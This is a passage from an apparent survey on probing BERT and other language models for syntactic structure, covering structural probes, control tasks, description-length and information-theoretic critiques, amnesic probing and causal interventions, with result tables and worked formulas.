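| Vectors or rule | UUAS (%) | Rank correlation of distances | Root identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
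| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors, averaged over nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors, through a random recurrent network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

The random recurrent network is the most informative baseline. It mixes information between words but has learned nothing about language, and it still scores about 60%. BERT-base scores 20 points higher. This gap is only a rough estimate of what BERT's training contributes, because the two models have different architectures.

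The tree takes up a small part of the vector space. Hewitt and Manning limited the number of rows in B, which is the number of dimensions left after the multiplication. They found no improvement beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, far fewer than the 768 of a BERT-base vector.

Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows how the probe handles nouns between a subject and its verb. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was" in the syntax tree and "store" is four links away, even though "store" comes right before "was". In a few similar examples, the probe kept the subject close to its verb even as the number of nouns in between grew. The probe's trees still contained mistakes that an ordinary parser wouldn't make, such as attaching "the" to a verb.

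A different probe can get a higher score from the same vectors. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay et al., 2020) compared the structural probe with a more conventional parser that had equally few parameters. The parser did better in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points of UUAS in English. A small model can therefore recover more of the tree than a structural probe with a UUAS of 80% does. The structural probe's score measures how well the tree fits one strict hypothesis, that a single linear map turns vector distances into tree distances for every pair of words.

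### Edge probing and the order of the layers

The structural probe has to find out which words belong together. In edge probing, the researcher supplies the words and the classifier only has to label them. Given "film" and "good", for example, it should answer "subject". *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. The frozen BERT produces a vector for each token at every layer.
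2. The classifier takes a weighted average of the layers, with weights that it learns for the task.
3. It combines the vectors of each word or phrase into one vector of fixed length.
4. A feed-forward network predicts the label.

The classifier receives only the vectors of the selected words, so any information about the rest of the sentence must already be in them.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used this method to find out which layers hold which kinds of information. They trained a series of classifiers for each task. The first could use only the starting vectors, and each later one could use one more layer. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in the score from adding layer ℓ, the "expected layer" of the task is

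E = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Suppose a classifier scores 60 with the starting vectors, then 80, 88 and 90 as layers 1, 2 and 3 become available. The improvements are 20, 8 and 2, and the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 2) / 30 = 1.4.

In BERT-large, parts of speech had the lowest expected layer, followed by phrases, dependency relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). BERT-base showed the same general order. Older language software ran separate programs for these tasks in much the same order, each using the output of the one before, hence the "pipeline" in the title.

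The order only holds on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers for lower layers label "toronto" as a city. In higher layers, once "toronto" is labelled as the thing being "smoked", its label changes to an organisation, the sports team. Many examples also need very few layers. In the sentences that Tenney and colleagues analysed individually, the classifiers already got 89% of the part-of-speech labels right from the starting vectors.

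Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) confirmed the measurements but disputed the conclusion. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, they pointed out that the tasks differ in how much text a classifier needs. They defined an example's context length as the distance from the start of its first word or phrase to the end of its last. In BERT-base, examples with longer contexts tend to need higher layers on several tasks, including dependency relations and coreference.

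Differences in example length can reverse a comparison between tasks. When Slobodkin and colleagues compared examples of similar length, dependency relations always had a lower expected layer than named entities (names of people, places and organisations). But if all the dependency examples are long and all the named-entity examples are short, dependency relations have the higher expected layer. By varying the mix of lengths, they could obtain 196 of the 5,040 possible orders for seven tasks. That share is small enough to show that BERT's layers constrain the order, but 196 is far too many for one dataset to establish a fixed sequence of processing steps.

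### Building trees from the bottom up

In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) combined the structural probe with the expected layer to see in which layers different parts of the same tree appear. They distinguished the links between the main verb and its direct dependents, which they call the macro-structure, from the links inside phrases such as the subject or object. In "The concert caused a major stir", the macro-structure links "caused" to "concert" and "stir". The links inside phrases join "the" to "concert", and "a" and "major" to "stir".

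They trained a structural probe for each layer on 40,000 Wikipedia sentences, using a weighted average of that layer and all the layers below it, and calculated the expected layer separately for each part of the tree. The macro-structure had the highest expected layer in both BERT-base and BERT-large, for all four sentence patterns tested. BERT therefore seems to form phrases first and then connect them to the verb. In GPT-2, both kinds of link had similar expected layers on the same sentences.

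Distance might explain part of BERT's pattern. A determiner is usually closer to its noun than the noun is to its verb, and Someya and colleagues did not compare links of equal length. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers of BERT-base are better at recovering long links, which fits either explanation. Distance can't be the whole reason, though, because GPT-2 didn't show the same order on the same sentences. The experiment also used only single-clause sentences, so it doesn't show how BERT combines clauses.

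Someya and colleagues also looked for a connection with BERT's behaviour by testing whether it gave a higher probability to "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" than to the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base preferred the grammatical version in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. When BERT-base failed, the macro-structure tended to appear too early, before the subject phrase was complete, whereas in BERT-large's failures it tended to appear too late. Someya and colleagues suggest that there is a best layer for connecting the subject to the verb, but each model failed fewer than 20 times, and nobody changed the timing to see whether the errors would change.

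### Long links and nested clauses

Short links are common in ordinary text, so a probe can get a good average score without handling long ones well. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested how a probe's accuracy on a link depends on the distance between its words in the sentence, the depth of the governor in the tree, and the surprisal of the words. Surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability a language model gives to a word in its context, so unexpected words have high surprisal. Most of their discussion concerns 7-billion-parameter decoders, but they ran the same tests on BERT-large.

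They used the structural probe and an extension called the polar probe, which some of them had introduced in 2024. The polar probe also recovers the type and direction of each link. It uses the vector between the two words after multiplication by B, and training adds a term for the angles between these vectors:

L_angle = average over pairs of links e, e′ of (cos(pₑ, pₑ′) − same(e, e′))²

Here pₑ is the vector for link e, always drawn the same way between governor and dependent, and "same" is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. The vector from "good" to "film" should therefore point the same way as the vector from "thin" to "plot" in "The plot was thin", since both join an adjective to its subject. It should be at right angles to the vector from "good" to "not". Reversing a link reverses its vector, so the probe can tell the governor from the dependent.

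On ordinary English web text, both probes became less accurate as distance and depth increased. At a depth of 10, they did about as well as the raw vectors without a trained map. Surprisal had little effect on their accuracy.

In ordinary text these properties tend to occur together, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 sentences to vary them separately. They lengthened the gap between subject and verb by adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A gap of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points, although the polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly.

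In sentences with nested clauses, the probes' accuracy depended more on the distance between words than on their depth in the tree. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are deepest in the tree but next to each other, while "mouse" and "moves" are at the top but far apart. The probes recovered the inner links more accurately than the outer ones.

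Nouns between the subject and the verb caused additional errors. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes often linked the verb to both "mouse" and "cat". A tree can't contain a loop, so the probes then left out another link, typically the one between "by" and "cat". Errors were more common when the two nouns were both singular or both plural. Lin and colleagues had seen a similar effect in BERT's attention. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that BERT-large had somewhat less trouble with these sentences than the decoders, perhaps because it processes context on both sides of each word.

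The probe may cause some of these errors. Most links in its training text are short, so B may fit short links best. BERT might also represent long links in a form that no linear map can extract. Low accuracy on long links therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing from the vectors.

### Which relations the probe recovers

UUAS also averages over very different grammatical relations. In the newspaper sentences used for the main analysis by Vigneaux and colleagues, six of the 42 relations account for 57% of the links, so the probe could fail on many of the others without lowering its score much. The researchers therefore calculated the share of links recovered for each relation separately. The table gives results for some of the relations in BERT-base, with invented examples. The last column shows the distance within which 90% of a relation's links fall, counting neighbouring words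 as distance 1.

| Relation | Example (dependent → governor) | Recovery | Distance (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expression | well → as, in "as well as" | highest | 1 |
| Passive auxiliary | was → released | highest | 2 |
| Adjective | dull → film | fairly high | 2 |
| Linking verb | was → good | fairly high | 4 |
| Relative clause | bored → film, in "the film that bored us" | fairly low | 9 |
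| Coordination | slow → dull, in "dull and slow" | fairly low | 13 |
| Adverbial clause | bored → left, in "we left because it bored us" | lowest | 17 |

The probe recovers adverbial clauses far less often than passive auxiliaries, although the two are about equally common in these sentences, so frequency doesn't explain the differences in recovery.

The distance between two linked words explains much of how well the link is recovered, but its effect varies with the type of link. For negation, linking verbs and auxiliaries, recovery falls almost exactly in line with the logarithm of the distance. For clauses that complete a verb, such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies", recovery hardly changes with distance, even though these links are among the longest.

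The variety of a relation's governors also matters. Vigneaux and colleagues measured it with a form of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's links in which word x is the governor. Z(x, y) is the similarity of words x and y, based on their fastText vectors, which don't depend on context. It is 1 for identical words and 0 for unrelated ones. If a relation has two equally common governors, H is 1 bit when they are unrelated and 0.07 bits when their similarity is 0.9, as it might be for "film" and "movie".

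Three quantities together predict much of the difference between relations in BERT-base:

recovery = 1.045 − 0.082 H − 0.252 M + 0.163 S

M is the average and S the standard deviation of the logarithm of the distance. For an invented relation with H = 3 and S = 0.5, the predicted recovery is about 71% if its words are typically two apart and about 36% if they are typically eight apart. Predicted recovery rises with S because, for a given average, a wider spread of distances includes more short links.

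The formula accounts for 73.6% of the variation between the 42 relations (R² = 0.736) when common relations are given more weight. Vigneaux and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models.

| Model | UUAS (%) | Effect of governor variety (H) | Effect of distance (M) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.5 | −0.082 | −0.252 | 0.736 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 78.8 | −0.067 | −0.226 | 0.609 |
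| ModernBERT-base | 76.2 | −0.056 | −0.216 | 0.700 |
| GPT-2 | 77.6 | −0.076 | −0.218 | 0.744 |
| GPT-J-6B | 78.3 | −0.069 | −0.193 | 0.746 |

BERT-base has the highest UUAS, although GPT-J has more than 50 times as many parameters. Evidently, a larger or newer model doesn't necessarily represent trees in a form that suits this probe better.

### How abstract the encoded syntax is

A fully abstract representation of the relation between a verb and its object wouldn't depend on the particular verb or on the number of words in between, so it would be the same for "saw the film" and "regretted the long and very dull film". The structural probe finds a representation that is only partly abstract by this standard. A single map works for most links in sentences that were not in its training data, but distance and the choice of governor both affect the result.

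Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of governor variety as measuring the limits of abstraction in language models. If a relation's governors have very different vectors, the model may have trouble representing all those links in the same way. Alternatively, the model may represent the links well, but in a way that a single linear map can't fit. The variety of the dependents had no comparable effect, which neither explanation obviously predicts. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest this is because many of BERT's specialist heads attend from the dependent to the governor, so finding the governor is the harder task.

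In Diego-Simón and colleagues' tests, a word's surprisal, or how unexpected it was, had a weak effect on the probe's accuracy. This is evidence that the probe relies on something more abstract than familiar combinations of words, because a probe that depended on those should do worse when a word is unexpected. But the sentences still consisted of real words, whose usual grammatical roles could help the probe, and tests with nonsense words provide less of this help.

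Models may also encode grammatical distinctions that dependency trees leave out. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on dependency distances and then applied them to three kinds of question:

- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

In each question, the second pronoun is one link from the last verb, so a probe that recovered only dependency distances should give the same distance every time. But the distance was larger for "him to eat" than for "him eat", and smaller for "he ate". This pattern held in most layers of each of the 13 decoders tested. The differences were modest, typically 0.1 to 0.3. The extra word "to" could explain the larger distance, but word order can't explain the smaller one, since "he" and "ate" are adjacent, as are "him" and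 "eat".

Chen and Chin explain the result with minimalist syntax, a theory by Noam Chomsky in which speakers build a sentence in stages called phases. Once a phase is complete, most of it becomes inaccessible to later operations. "He ate" counts as a phase because it is a clause with its own tense, but "him to eat" doesn't. Chen and Chin propose that models represent words as closer together when they belong to the same completed phase.

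The theory alone doesn't predict the smaller distance. The boundary of another, smaller phase also separates "he" from "ate", which should put them farther apart, so Chen and Chin have to assume that the shared clause matters more than this boundary. A simpler explanation would be that "he" and "ate" are closer because a subject pronoun goes with a tensed verb.

To test this, they left the words of the question unchanged and replaced only the model's internal vector for the main verb. For example, they replaced the vector for "expect" with the one for "think" in "What did she expect him to eat?" If the phase account is right, "him" and "eat" should move closer together, while "what" and "him" should move apart. The opposite replacement should reverse both changes. All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. In those models at least, the grammar of the pronoun and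 the verb can't be the whole explanation, because neither word changed.

None of the 13 models belongs to the BERT family. According to Chen and Chin, Kennedy (2025) had already found evidence in BERT and other small models that the distance between "what" and the second pronoun also depends on the type of clause. Chen and Chin found the contrast between "he ate" and "him to eat" themselves, but they did not test it in BERT.

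## What a successful probe proves about the model

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovers about 80% of the syntactic links between words in newspaper sentences from BERT-base's vectors. Later papers often cite this result as evidence that BERT knows syntax, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) point out in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* that Hewitt and Manning were more cautious.

A successful probe shows that BERT encodes and uses syntax only if four assumptions hold. The probe's score has to come from BERT's vectors and not from the probe's own training. The vectors have to offer something the plain sentence doesn't. The probe has to rely on grammar, not on word meaning. BERT itself has to use the information the probe found. Experiments have cast doubt on all four assumptions, at least in some cases.

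### Whether the probe learned the task itself

A probe trains on thousands of labelled sentences, so it may simply memorise labels. If it can identify the word "film" from a vector, it only has to memorise that "film" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the usual 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag in every sentence. "Film" might always be a past-tense verb, for example, and "good" a preposition. To do well on this control task, a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

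They made a similar control task for dependency links. They randomly assigned each word one of three rules, which linked it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
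|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe is nearly as accurate on the real tags but much worse at memorising random ones. Choosing a probe is harder for dependency links, because the more accurate probe is also the less selective one. Hewitt and Liang accept that the simpler probe may miss some information about trees.

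Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. The linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer only because it's easier to tell which word each of that layer's vectors represents.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that the vectors lack syntax, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that the vectors may themselves contain what the control task requires, so a high control score may not be due to the probe alone. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets low selectivity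 more cautiously, as a sign that we can't tell where the probe's accuracy comes from.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), that shortcut was a vector's position in a chain of reasoning, so the control shuffled the labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

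### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that gave high selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that makes this search unnecessary. Suppose two people both have the vectors, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, and it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A good probe makes the message short, but the receiver also needs the probe, which adds to the total number of bits.

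The "online code" includes this cost indirectly. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any probe. Both people train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(next block of labels | their vectors)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block and θᵢ is the probe after i blocks.

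For example, take eight words that are each a noun or a verb. The first two labels require 1 bit each. Suppose the probe then gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 for each of the next two words, and 0.95 for each of the last four. The total is 2 + 0.64 + 0.30, or about 2.9 bits. With random labels the probabilities might be only 0.5 and then 0.6, for a total of about 6.9 bits. Even if the probe eventually memorised all the random labels, the slow start would have made the message longer.

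Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large probe. The table gives the online code length in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

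With the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags is much longer. When ten probe designs were tested on these vectors, accuracy was misleading for eight of them, while code length was not misleading for any.

Another version of the method penalizes the probe's parameters directly and prunes units during training. On layer 1, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags but 272 and 260 for the random ones, because the real tags follow a simpler rule.

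Code length also separates trained from untrained models better than accuracy does. In naming the type of a dependency link, accuracy was 94.0% with ELMo's first layer and 90.3% with random weights in its place, while the code lengths were 74 and 106 kilobits. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) still uses the method. Code length measures how regular the relation between vectors and labels is, but not whether the model uses that relation.

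### No more syntax than in the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the amount by which the vectors R reduce uncertainty about a grammatical label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vectors, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that no calculation can add information. For any function c,

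I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

BERT calculates its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else, so

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

Now assume that no two sentences get exactly the same vectors. Some function BERT⁻¹ can then recover the sentence from its vectors, and the theorem applies again:

I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

Each quantity is at least as large as the other, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the words do. The assumption seems mild, since there are far more possible vectors than sentences, although the proof does not account for rounding in a real computer.

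Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. They also reject the preference for simple probes. A weak probe only gives a lower estimate of the same quantity, they argue, so researchers should use the most accurate one they can build. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a vector that encodes the answer. They add that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so it's odd to penalise probes for it.

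The proof would apply equally to an encrypted copy of the sentence, or to a BERT with random weights that gave every sentence different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues themselves acknowledge the best reply, that what matters is how easily the information can be extracted. A reader without the key can't use an encrypted text. The layer on top of BERT likewise can't use information that would take a large network to extract, because it can do only a simple calculation with the [CLS] vector. Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, and description length is one candidate. *Pareto Probing* (2020) instead weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because a researcher can game either one alone.

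This reply narrows the claim about BERT. The structural probe's success can show that BERT put the sentence's syntax into a form that a single linear map can mostly recover, but not that BERT added the syntax to the sentence.

Pimentel and colleagues also compared a multilingual BERT with context-free fastText vectors in 11 languages. For parts of speech, BERT was better in only five. In several others it did worse, which would be impossible with a perfect probe. They attribute this to limited training data. For types of dependency link, BERT was better in every language. In English, uncertainty about the type fell from 4.48 bits to 1.00 with fastText and to 0.45 with BERT. They describe the difference as a modest 12% of the total, but it is also more than half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText. The probe received both linked words, so this experiment doesn't show how much BERT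 helps in finding the links.

### Sentences made of nonsense words

Even if the information comes from BERT, it may not be syntax. A probe might link "chef" to "cooked" because chefs cook, regardless of the sentence's grammar. To separate grammar from meaning, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell took English web sentences and replaced many of their nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words with the right endings. "The films ended" might become "The plons drelled", which has the same correct syntax tree. They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and tested the probes on the altered sentences.

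One was the parser-like probe from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*. Its UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. It still scored 20.4 points higher with BERT than with fastText vectors combined with BERT's position vectors, which contain no information about the rest of the sentence.

The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured its performance by the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances, and compared it with a baseline that uses the most common links for sentences of a given length. On the nonsense sentences, BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

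So both probes rely partly on the meanings of words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax, because a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, and they didn't have enough invented words for that. BERT's tokenizer also probably splits many invented words into unfamiliar pieces, which may put BERT at a disadvantage unrelated to syntax.

Diego-Simón and colleagues found that surprisal hardly affects the probes, so they expected the probes to work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep links. This finding is compatible with the results for invented words if the probes depend more on familiar words than on familiar combinations of words.

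Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also argue that undirected trees are too simple a test. A five-word sentence such as "The film was not good" has only 125 possible trees, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and 36 types of link would raise the number to more than a billion.

### Properties the task doesn't require

The remaining assumption is that the model uses what the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a given property could not help. For tense, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past. They did the same for number, with one set of pairs in which both subjects were singular and another in which both objects were. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large random samples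 of the full dataset.

The table gives the probe's accuracy on one of their models, a BiLSTM that averages its vectors. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Trained on mixed examples (%) | Trained where the property never varies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probe recovers each property almost equally well whether or not that property varied in training. Much of the information comes from the pre-trained word vectors that the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting vectors instead, the probe's score for tense dropped to about 63%, but it was still the same whether or not tense varied in training.

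They found the same thing in an artificial task with strings of letters. A model had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller models retained less of this information, so a network with spare capacity may keep information it doesn't need.

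None of these models was a Transformer. The problem could well be greater for a fine-tuned BERT, which starts from a whole network trained to predict words. If a probe finds information about subjects and objects in a BERT sentiment classifier, that information may be left over from pre-training.

### Removing a property from the vectors

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by deleting a property from BERT-base's vectors and measuring how well the model still predicts words. The procedure has four steps:

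1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure the change in accuracy.

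For a single direction w, step 2 replaces a vector h with

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then h′ is (1, −1), and its dot product with w is zero. Any other vector changed in the same way also has a dot product of zero with w, so a classifier that uses w can no longer tell the vectors apart.

Deleting anything from a vector may do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The property matters only if removing it does more harm than removing the random directions. The table shows results for the last layer when BERT has to predict a hidden word.

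| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before (%) | After random removal (%) | After removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 71.2 | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 675 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 240 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of named entity | 90.7 | 95 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
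| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The evidence is clearest for the 12 parts of speech, where removing the property lowered accuracy by 24 points and removing random directions lowered it by about 2. The loss was greatest for grammatical words. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

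Phrase boundaries are easy for a probe to find, but removing them from BERT's last layer makes little difference to its word predictions. When the word to be predicted was not masked, removing them raised accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to about 94.3%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. When they removed the boundaries from the middle layers, predictions of masked words worsened more.

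The result for dependency links with masked words is uninformative, because the removal left nothing useful in the vectors and random removal did exactly as much harm. The count of 820 removed directions exceeds the 768 dimensions of BERT-base's vectors because it comes from 20 rounds of removing 41 directions, some of which must overlap. With visible words, removing 738 directions lowered accuracy to 7.1%, compared with 12.3% for random ones. Elazar and colleagues conclude from this that dependency information is important for word prediction, but the gap is small given that both procedures destroy nearly all the information in the vectors.

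They also report almost no correlation between how well a probe recovers a property and how much removing it matters. This is weak evidence of a general rule because it covers only six properties, but the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

### What removal can miss

Removal can delete more than the intended property, because a direction that helps to predict part of speech may also carry information about word position or meaning. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 20% for types of dependency link, so in the second case the procedure had removed much more than the link types.

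Deleting a property can also remove too little, because the method only removes what a linear classifier can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers still recovered most of it. Those layers had evidently rebuilt it from what remained. A small effect from deletion therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the property. Kadem and Zheng's 2026 warning about redundant components also applies here.

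In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found such redundancy in BERT. They split its 768-number vectors in half and estimated how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the tree. The estimates were 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information, like the bit) for the halves and 2.7 for the whole vector, so most of the information about depth is in both halves.

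If BERT's vectors hold two copies of the same syntactic information, a probe may read one while BERT uses the other. A researcher who then intervenes by changing the probe's copy sees no effect and wrongly concludes that BERT doesn't use syntax. Tucker and colleagues therefore trained their probe with dropout, which hides a random part of each vector, so that the probe had to learn to use every copy.

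### Changing the parse

Tucker and colleagues didn't delete syntax but changed it. In "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", the man may have seen both the girl and the dog, or "the dog" may begin a new clause. The missing verb should be "were" in the first case and "was" in the second. They adjusted BERT's vectors in small steps until the probe's output matched one of the two trees, and then let the remaining layers run. (Activation patching, a related method, copies a vector from another sentence instead.)

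The plural tree made plural verbs more likely, and the singular tree made singular verbs more likely. This is better evidence that the model uses syntax than a drop in accuracy after syntactic information is deleted, because damage to the vectors alone wouldn't push the predictions in the right direction both times. The probe for tree depth had little or no effect without dropout and a much larger effect with it.

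The results for fine-tuned models depended on the task. In a BERT fine-tuned for question answering, changing the tree changed the answer to questions such as "Who was tall?", an effect that an earlier study with ordinary probes had not found. Supplying the correct tree also improved the model's answers about sentences like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", where only the verb shows what was green. The improvement shrank when the researchers combined very high dropout with large changes to the vectors, perhaps because the vectors no longer resembled any that BERT normally produces.

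In two BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing the syntax tree never shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 1%. One already got 99% of a set of grammatical test sentences right, so the correct tree could hardly have helped it. The other always answered that the second sentence followed, which gave it a score of 50%, and the correct tree didn't improve that. Both started from the same pre-trained BERT as the question-answering model, so evidence that BERT uses syntax for one task may not apply to another, such as sentiment.

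## Whether BERT depends on word order

"The plot was good, not bad" and "The plot was bad, not good" contain the same words but have opposite meanings. A classifier can get both right only if word order affects its output. BERT receives word order through its position vectors, and experiments show that it can use this information when it helps with a task. But on common benchmarks, including film reviews, most of its predictions stay the same when researchers shuffle the words.

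### A network without position vectors

Without position vectors, BERT could not tell the two sentences apart at all. To prove this, let the rows of a matrix X be the tokens' starting vectors without position information, and let P be a permutation matrix, which puts the rows in a different order. PX is then the input for the reordered sentence. Its queries, keys and values are the old ones in the new order, so a head's output is

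softmax(PQ(PK)ᵀ / √d) PV
= softmax(P QKᵀ Pᵀ / √d) PV
= P softmax(QKᵀ / √d) PᵀPV
= P softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

P and Pᵀ can move outside the softmax because the softmax treats each row separately and gives a score the same weight wherever it appears in the row. PᵀP cancels out because Pᵀ undoes the reordering that P applies.

The output therefore consists of the same vectors as before, in the new order, a property called permutation equivariance. The residual connections, normalisation steps and feed-forward network process each token separately, so a whole layer has the same property, and so does a stack of 12 layers. [CLS] stays in first place when the words move, so its final vector is identical for both sentences about the plot. The classifier gives both sentences the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

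The proof doesn't apply to decoders. Their tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so order has an effect even without position vectors.

BERT and RoBERTa get word order only from position vectors, as Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. They trained a simple classifier to judge which of two words comes first in a sentence, using only the words' final vectors. After 2,000 training examples, it was right 81.5% of the time with an ordinary RoBERTa. With a RoBERTa pre-trained without position vectors, it was right 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

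### Vectors, predictions and tasks

Sensitivity to word order can mean three different things:

- The vectors are sensitive if reordering the words changes the vectors that BERT computes for them.
- The prediction is sensitive if reordering the words changes the label or its probability.
- The task requires word order if no classifier that ignores order can do well on it.

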